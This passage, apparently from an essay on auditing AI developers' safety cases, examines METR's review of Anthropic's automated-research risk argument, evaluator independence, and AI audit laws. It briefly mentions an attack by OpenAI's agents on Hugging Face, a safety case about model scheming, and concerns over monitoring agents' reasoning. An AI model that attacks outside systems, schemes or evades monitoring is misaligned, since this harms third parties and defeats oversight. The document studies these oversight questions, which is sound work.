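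Stein-Perlman also showed how much a score can depend on details that companies often leave out. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. On a subset of RE-Bench, another test of AI research, a Claude model scored 0.51 when METR tested it and 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain the difference.

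### What has changed since 2025

Researchers responded partly by proposing a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It asks developers to disclose what they tested, how they tested it, and how the results inform their decisions. Developers had a lot of room to improve their reporting. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that outsiders could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question-and-answer tests, for which example questions were usually public. These made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of DeepMind's.

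*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes how the companies also changed their arguments, and began to rely on filters and other protections against misuse. OpenAI and especially Anthropic published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that the protections worked, though not a complete safety case. DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. A company that changes its argument to rely on safeguards can therefore still give thin reasons.

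Anthropic's 2026 risk reports are much fuller than the documents Stein-Perlman read, but METR still found that one section of the February report didn't support its own conclusion.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

The section covers the danger that AI models will do research and development (R&D) themselves and speed up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries. A model with dangerous goals could also use the new technology. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as "very low". The argument takes up five pages and has roughly this form:

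1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other important fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Anthropic listed five sources of evidence about the model's abilities.

| Evidence | Result | Use to the argument |
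|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering | The model solved 21.24 on average | Shows a limit, but on bug fixing rather than research |
| First internal suite of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Can no longer show a limit |
| Second internal suite of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the pass mark of 0.6 | Fails to rule out parity with an entry-level researcher |
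| Survey of 16 technical staff | Anthropic reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold | The main support for the claim |
| Trend in the performance of successive models | Fairly steady progress for about a year | Weak, since Anthropic had low confidence in it |

A score above 0.6 doesn't show that the model could do a researcher's job. Anthropic designed the suite so that a low score would be good evidence that the model couldn't, but the suite no longer provided that evidence. Most of the tests had the same problem, so the conclusion was based mainly on the opinions of 16 people.

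Staff did give some reasons in the survey. They reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. These observations are more useful to an outsider than the count of votes, because somebody can test them. Staff also estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

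### The survey's lowest answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focuses on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. METR began the official review on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic gave it a non-public supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants.

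The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 40% would both have chosen it, so a reader can't tell from the answer which of these opinions the staff held. METR rated this as a significant issue and the small number of respondents as only a minor one. The ratings make sense, because even if a thousand employees had all chosen the lowest answer, a reader would know only that they put the chance below 50%.

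A model that can't do an entry-level job surely can't automate all of a company's research, so Anthropic could fairly reply that the chance of full automation must be lower than the staff's estimate for replacing one junior colleague. But the survey doesn't show how much lower, and showing that a catastrophe has a less than even chance of happening isn't enough to rate its risk "very low".

Anthropic explained that the five people who first gave a higher answer had either forecast an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR was at first unsure how much the follow-up had pressured them. After receiving summaries of the messages, it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong and rated the issue as minor.

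Even a gentle follow-up can distort the total if only some people get one. Anthropic would contact an employee who misread the question and wrongly chose "likely", giving them a chance to correct the mistake, but not one who wrongly chose "unlikely". The corrections can therefore only make the model look less capable.

Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. The earlier account that all five had changed their answers was therefore wrong about one of them. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

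The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. According to its title and first lines, Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed ASL-4, the company's next level of protections. The crucial question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could make staff somewhat more likely to understate what the model could do. METR had also learned from its own randomised trials with software developers that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the most anyone could get out of a model they themselves had used only briefly.

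### The gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would have fixed only the first step. METR also objected that Anthropic had given no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought it probably was one, but if models became dangerous in biology or cyberwarfare before they could automate AI research, a test of AI research would give no warning. Anthropic could compare models with human experts in each field, or run trials to measure how much a model helps those experts.

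The more serious gap is that Anthropic ruled out full automation but not the danger from partial automation. METR described a company in which AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction of research. This isn't full automation, but progress might still become dramatically faster.

Anthropic seems to have recognised this elsewhere in the same section, where its recommendations for the whole industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It judged that its models didn't meet this threshold "in light of the above analysis", but that analysis was mostly about full automation. Its limited attention to acceleration matters more because the staff's median estimate was that productivity had doubled. That estimate doesn't show that the pace of AI progress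 had doubled, since progress also depends on computing power and METR distrusts such estimates, but Anthropic needed to explain why it was no cause for concern.

### Why METR still agreed

METR rated five of the claims in the section.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
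| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need fuller reports | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

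METR accepted the premise about the model and the conclusion about the risk, but was uncertain about the warrant connecting them. It based its conclusion on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key fields, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating R&D in any of them. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, scores on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this private evidence meaningful but not enough without the outside evidence.

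METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. But the outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right, so it recorded no critical issues. METR acknowledged that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical.

Comparing reviews by counting critical issues could be misleading, because if two developers published equally bad arguments, the one whose model had been on sale for longer would get the better ratings. A support audit should therefore rate the argument on the developer's evidence alone. Much of the outside evidence also came after the release, so under the Chenery rule it couldn't justify the decision as Anthropic made it.

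### The original and updated reviews

METR gave Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and two versions of its review on April 27. It published both versions in May, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The original version covers the report as it stood, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

Two issues are missing from the updated version. The significant issue about the miscounted answer was removed because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never directly answered. The other, a minor issue, was that Anthropic's report left out the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model, so the omission made the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was. Four significant and three minor issues remain.

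The corrections made Anthropic's account of the survey accurate but didn't make the survey any stronger. In the original executive summary, METR reports a significant issue with how the evidence is presented, while in the updated one it reports none. Both times, it finds that the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. A developer could accurately quote only the favourable rating from the update and still confuse readers about whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

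METR also based the updated ratings on two edits that Anthropic had not yet published, and promised another update if the published changes materially affected its opinion. Those edits are the only direct response to the review that METR describes. Rewording a table could not resolve the criticism about weak evidence, because that required new evidence.

Anthropic's February rating for automated research was "very low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an August rating of "low", held with noticeably less conviction because the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also published scores on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a model used only inside the company scored 62.8%. Scores like these can show a model getting closer to a threshold before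 the majority changes its judgment from "unlikely" to "likely".

### A weapons finding that depended on a few experts

Anthropic also relied on a small number of people when it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. Outsiders who examined the public evidence in September 2026 thought this conclusion was probably right but depended too heavily on subjective assessments. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

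Three specialists may give better evidence on a question like this than thirty ordinary employees, so the number alone doesn't make the finding unsound. But a reader can't tell how much the finding depends on who the three were, or whether Anthropic would have reported a split opinion, asked more experts or changed its conclusion if one of them had disagreed. The finding is therefore both a bare expert judgement and a decision with no stated threshold.

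The automated tests were less informative than they could have been. In a biological design task, people had two to three hours to work, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The outside reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They couldn't be sure that the token limit lowered the model's score, but Anthropic could check by raising the limit and running the test again.

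For other risks, such as models acting on their own, Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model. It disclosed no similar outside check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data behind the finding and ask follow-up questions. They pointed to a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as a template for this kind of access.

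METR's review of the automated-research section shows that fuller access can both weaken the published argument and strengthen the conclusion. The public report gave the result of the staff survey but not the exact answers on offer, which turned out to be its worst weakness. METR learned about the missing answer in private correspondence, but other private evidence made METR less worried about the model. An auditor who expects only one of these effects will probably misread what the developer shares.

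### Four verdicts and an auditor's opinions

Financial auditors have standard opinions for accounts they can't simply approve. They give a qualified opinion when the accounts are fair except for a stated problem that is serious but confined to one part, and an adverse opinion when serious, widespread errors make the accounts as a whole misleading. They disclaim an opinion, meaning they decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence and what is missing could affect the accounts widely. These opinions correspond only partly to the verdicts a support audit needs.

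| Verdict on a claim | What the auditor found | Nearest opinion on accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence and reasons justify the claim with the confidence the developer states | Unqualified, or "clean" |
| Unsupported | The auditor has examined what the developer relies on, and it does not justify the claim | No exact counterpart |
| Contradicted | The evidence makes the claim probably false | Adverse, if the case depends on the claim |
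| Cannot be determined | The auditor hasn't seen enough to judge | Disclaimer |

Financial auditing has no exact counterpart to "unsupported" because the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts, not on the company's argument for them. If a company keeps poor records but its bank and customers confirm every important figure, the auditor can give a clean opinion and separately tell the board that the records are bad. METR did much the same with the automated-research section, though in public.

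A qualified opinion is hard to apply to a chain of reasoning. A mistake in the value of one warehouse may leave the rest of the accounts intact, but an argument with four necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, so the auditor can't approve it "except for" the third step. A qualified opinion works better for a whole risk report. Anthropic's February report covered four separate threats, so a reviewer could find one section unsupported without rejecting the others. METR didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

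The verdict should also name the evidence it covers. OpenAI's published results for o3 did not support the claim that the model was below the dangerous level, since its scores were close to or above those of experts. The results didn't contradict the claim either, because answering questions about biology isn't the same as helping a novice make a weapon. An auditor could write that the claim is "unsupported by the published report" and that whether OpenAI's private evidence supports it "cannot be determined". If a developer confirms that it has no other evidence, the second verdict also becomes "unsupported".

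"Cannot be determined" is the right verdict only if something the auditor hasn't seen could change the answer. METR had seen the survey questions and results, so it knew what the survey could show. More access would have told it more about the model but wouldn't have made the survey better evidence. Auditors may be tempted to write "cannot be determined" whenever they are unsure, since it sounds less critical.

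### An unsupported claim may be true

A developer's conclusion can be correct even when its tests don't support it, so an auditor can't infer from poor tests that the conclusion is false. Stein-Perlman describes how Meta tested a model's hacking ability so poorly that other researchers, using better methods, raised its performance on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests couldn't have established it.

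Thin reasons can still be weak evidence that the developer has nothing better. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of developers with strong evidence would publish it, and that those without it can't. If a reader starts at even odds that a developer has strong evidence and then sees none in its report, the probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 29%. Far fewer developers would publish evidence that could help someone build a weapon, so a reader can infer less when a report omits a secret laboratory test than when it omits how many employees answered a survey.

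How to respond to an unsupported safety claim depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, an unsupported claim is enough to delay the release. But a regulator who must show that the model is dangerous before stopping it needs other evidence, because a lack of support for the safety claim isn't evidence of danger. The auditor should let whoever sets the rule decide who must prove what, and should avoid prejudging that decision by, for example, calling the model "unproven" in one paragraph and "unsafe" in the next.

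### The stated reasons may not be the real ones

A developer can write a clear and consistent argument for a decision it made on other grounds. The auditor sees the argument but not the discussions that led to the decision. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect in practice on what companies trained, released or protected. If he was right, an auditor who weighed those results was checking evidence that had little effect on the decision.

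A threshold set in advance lets an outsider compare what the developer promised to do with what it did. Changes to a threshold deserve the same attention. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that a set of biology questions had become saturated and that it no longer considered them valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models noted below-threshold scores on the same questions without mentioning this earlier judgement. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the report didn't include it.

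thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects that a company whose model crosses one harmlessly will change the threshold, and that a company whose model is plainly dangerous will act even if it hasn't crossed. He accepts that rules sometimes need relaxing, but thinks the bar for changing one in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is. If he is right about how companies behave, the threshold isn't the real reason for the decision in either case. Somebody's judgement is, and the auditor needs to see the grounds for it.

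Anthropic's second research suite is a less clear example. Opus 4.6 scored above the pass mark, but Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic may have had good reasons to give the survey more weight, or it may have been confident of that conclusion before it saw either result. An auditor who has only the published report can judge only whether the stated reasons are good enough, and should state the verdict in those terms.

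### When the reviewer helps to write the argument

METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people give any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. It suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might give earlier warning than staff opinions. If Anthropic follows this advice and METR reviews the result, METR will partly be judging its own design.

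An auditor could avoid this by pointing out faults and never suggesting repairs. That would protect the auditor's independence, but the public would get weaker safety cases, and developers would waste time guessing what the auditor wanted. A sensible compromise is to ask for the developer's own reason first, for example, "Why do you treat AI research as an early proxy?" If the auditor instead starts with "You could argue that AI research is easier to automate than biology", the developer gets an argument it may never have considered, and the auditor won't be able to tell afterwards whether the developer believes it.

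The auditor should also keep the first verdict on record. METR's recommendation that people read the original review helps preserve it. When a developer adopts a reviewer's argument or test, the next review could identify that part, and someone other than the reviewer could check it.

### Longer documents can look better supported

If auditors mark developers down for thin reasons, developers will write more. Some of the extra text will be useful, but a developer can also add background, repeat results and describe procedures without strengthening the weak step. thezvi complains that in its 186-page August report, Anthropic more or less concedes his objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A reader who stops after the concession may think that Anthropic has dealt with the problem.

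The February report shows that length is a poor guide to which conclusions will last. Anthropic spent about three times as many pages on known chemical and biological weapons as on automated research, and described filters, monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme and other safeguards. It rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that rating for the worse because it had discovered that some of its filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this more serious than the changed misalignment rating that most newspapers led with. An auditor who graded the February report on how fully it explained the safeguards would have preferred the weapons section, despite its undiscovered fault.

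An auditor can avoid rewarding length by crossing out each passage in turn and checking whether the verdict on any claim would change, then grading only the passages that matter to a verdict. In the automated-research section, crossing out the saturated tests would change little, while crossing out the survey would leave the main claim almost without support. A developer could then do well with one page that states the claim, the result that would have changed the decision, the result it got, and where an auditor can see the data. Stein-Perlman thought that explaining results and saying what would change the company's mind should be easy, and that better testing and real accountability would be harder.

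## How reliable and how independent the reviewers are

The careful neighbour decides that the village hall committee hasn't shown that its floor is safe for dancing, and pins a letter saying so to the noticeboard. Villagers who read it may have questions about her. As a retired bookkeeper, she could have misunderstood the barrel test. She has a reason to find fault, because she lives next door and would like a quiet Saturday night. She also rents her garage from the committee, and the committee read the letter before she pinned it up.

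A reviewer needs competence, independence and freedom to publish, and can have one without the others. If any of them is missing, the public report may not mention a flaw in the safety case. An expert who depends on the developer may notice the flaw but leave it out, an independent amateur may miss it, and an independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement may find it but not disclose it.

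### The adviser on the Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

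He found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and hadn't told its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. People on the project assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The ministry's project team had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ failed to read BAE's reports and sent someone with an inadequate briefing to a meeting about accepting the work, but it still supported the safety case. He called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

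QinetiQ had plenty of engineers and was a separate company from BAE, so a reader who checked only its qualifications and formal independence would have found little to worry about. The ministry may have been worse off with an adviser than without one, since QinetiQ's support gave the project team a reason not to look further. This is another reason for reviewers of AI safety cases to list what they read and how they checked it.

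### How often financial auditors fall short

The PCAOB sets standards for American auditors and inspects their work. In 39% of the audits it examined in its 2024 inspections, it found that the firm hadn't obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong, just as an unsupported safety claim may be true. Still, the auditors are experienced professionals who know that an inspector may check their work. Nobody inspects reviews of AI safety cases in this way, and there is no good reason to assume their reviewers make fewer mistakes.

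### How well people review safety arguments

Researchers have studied safety cases more than the people who review them. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and found that logical fallacies were common and followed similar themes. But counting the fallacies in a document doesn't show how many a typical reviewer would catch.

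*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how reviewers may have to search a developer's documents for the argument before they can assess it. The safety case's author may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as its engineers do. Most reviewers work by hand, which takes a lot of time and labour.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) measures how far reviewers agree, using human scores for 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was present but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Consistent scores would make the results more trustworthy, but reviewers can agree on every defeater they score and still overlook an important doubt.

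Controlled experiments on inspections of software documents offer better evidence about what people miss. Students and professionals who each searched for particular kinds of fault found more faults than those who used a general checklist. The checklist readers did no better than people with no set method. Meetings didn't increase the number of faults found, because groups dropped about as many faults that individuals had already found as they added new ones. Safety arguments aren't software documents, but these results support giving each reviewer a specific job and keeping their separate notes.

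Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. A reviewer who follows the author's reasoning can easily pick up the same bias, which is one reason to build a counter-case.

Reviewers could estimate how many defeaters they have missed. Suppose two people examine the same argument separately, and one finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second person found half of the first person's defeaters, so a rough guess is that she found half of all defeaters, which puts the total at 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since both people will tend to notice the same obvious faults.

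This method only works if both reviewers read the same material. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the two reviewers who checked the logic of DeepMind's case began with separate branches of it, so they had no independent lists of the same material to compare. A team could also insert known errors into a practice document and count how many its members find, as Verma did to test language models on citations.

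### Changing who pays the auditor

Reviewers may also see a fault and not report it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a field experiment that tested this in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with these rules:

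- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

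Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms could measure accurately when it was in their interest, so incompetence can't explain most of the false readings.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little if nobody repeated the measurements.

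A smoke reading is also easier to check than a judgement about an AI model. An engineer can put another probe in the chimney, but no instrument measures whether a test resembles deployment closely enough. Some answers in a support audit can be checked, such as whether a cited page supports a sentence or how many employees answered a survey. A second team could recheck a random sample of these. If it found that a reviewer had been careless or lenient, readers would have reason to doubt that reviewer's harder judgements too.

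### How developers choose and pay AI reviewers

Anthropic has published criteria for choosing the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have significant experience testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have incentives to be candid. For example, Anthropic says it would not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

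The third criterion concerns conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice.

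These criteria exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the word "entirely" means that an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. The reviewers also know that Anthropic will choose the reviewers again next time.

A reviewer can depend on a developer without being paid by it, and METR is an example. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, except that it can use their products without paying for all the computing power, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It acknowledges that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under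 "soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them.

A developer can limit a review by giving the reviewer little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days and received four, NPR reports. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public knows about the shortfall because SecureBio disclosed it under that standard. The test results alone wouldn't have shown how rushed the work was.

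Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with access much like an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic's criteria apply to reviewers of Risk Reports, so they may not cover this arrangement.

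Reviewers can also be biased against a developer. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI could have a reason to emphasise danger. Readers can allow for either bias more easily if the reviewer discloses its funding, access and personal connections.

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for several of these protections. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. With several groups, one may fully report a problem that another plays down.

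### Permission to publish

In its policy, Anthropic promises that reviewers can publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The exception is confidential information, such as trade secrets or the size of a model.

METR had less freedom when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, because the terms of the review let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic evidently didn't use the veto to hide bad news, since METR published its finding that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. But readers can't tell whether METR worded anything more gently because of the veto.

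A veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees six favourable reviews out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. A developer could prevent this by announcing each review when it begins, so people notice if one never appears.

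A developer may also decide not to commission a review. thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. The report did include a review by Claude, which may have caught some mistakes, but Anthropic trained Claude, and the report is about the risks of Anthropic's own models. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research that autumn, but did not review the rest of the 186-page document in the same way.

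### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside reviewers often depend on employees to explain what a document leaves out. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

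OpenAI first explained the dismissals on October 1, when it told the news agency AFP that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

The researchers published their own account on October 8. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends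 firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company did not explain what the three had shared or with whom, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

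An outsider can't determine which account is right without OpenAI's investigation file and the messages to METR. Both could be partly true if someone broke a rule about documents while doing the job OpenAI had given him. Whichever is true, employees now have a reason to hesitate when an auditor asks them a question. A developer could reduce that hesitation by stating in writing, in advance, what each employee may share and who settles disputes about it.

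In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak to the relevant staff. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

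Some researchers consider the access too narrow. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

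With an approved list, the company can protect secrets more easily, but it also knows who has spoken to the assessors. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately.

### What the law asks of auditors

On September 9, 2026, California adopted two laws on AI auditing. Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations, whose credentials the state recognises. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit can help limit their legal liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

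The original deadline for registration was January 1, 2029, and an executive order on September 18 brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Registered auditors have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

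These rules apply to audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so a review of a voluntary risk report could fall outside them. The ban on evaluating one's own work would still be sensible for such reviews, particularly if a developer adopts a survey that its reviewer helped to design.

An audit report under the California law must state its scope, objectives and results, and include supporting documentation. Auditors must also file a procedure that refers to standards from bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, and NIST, the US standards institute. Mondaq describes no rule about how much evidence a safety claim needs or how an auditor should judge an inference, so two registered auditors could apply different tests to the same argument.

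The September order also convened experts to recommend stronger laws. According to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the experts were to consider having developers' risk assessments verified under standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. That option would have let the auditors set the standard of evidence.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the experts' report Newsom presented in November recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state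 could revoke a verifier's licence for insufficient independence or expertise. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them, and standards for testing models wouldn't necessarily cover how an auditor should judge a written safety case.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The Code also calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This comes closest to a standard of evidence, since external validity concerns whether test results carry over to real use. But it applies to individual evaluations and provides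 no test for when a whole argument justifies its conclusion.

The US government has a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. The article gives no rules for choosing the auditors or judging their evidence.

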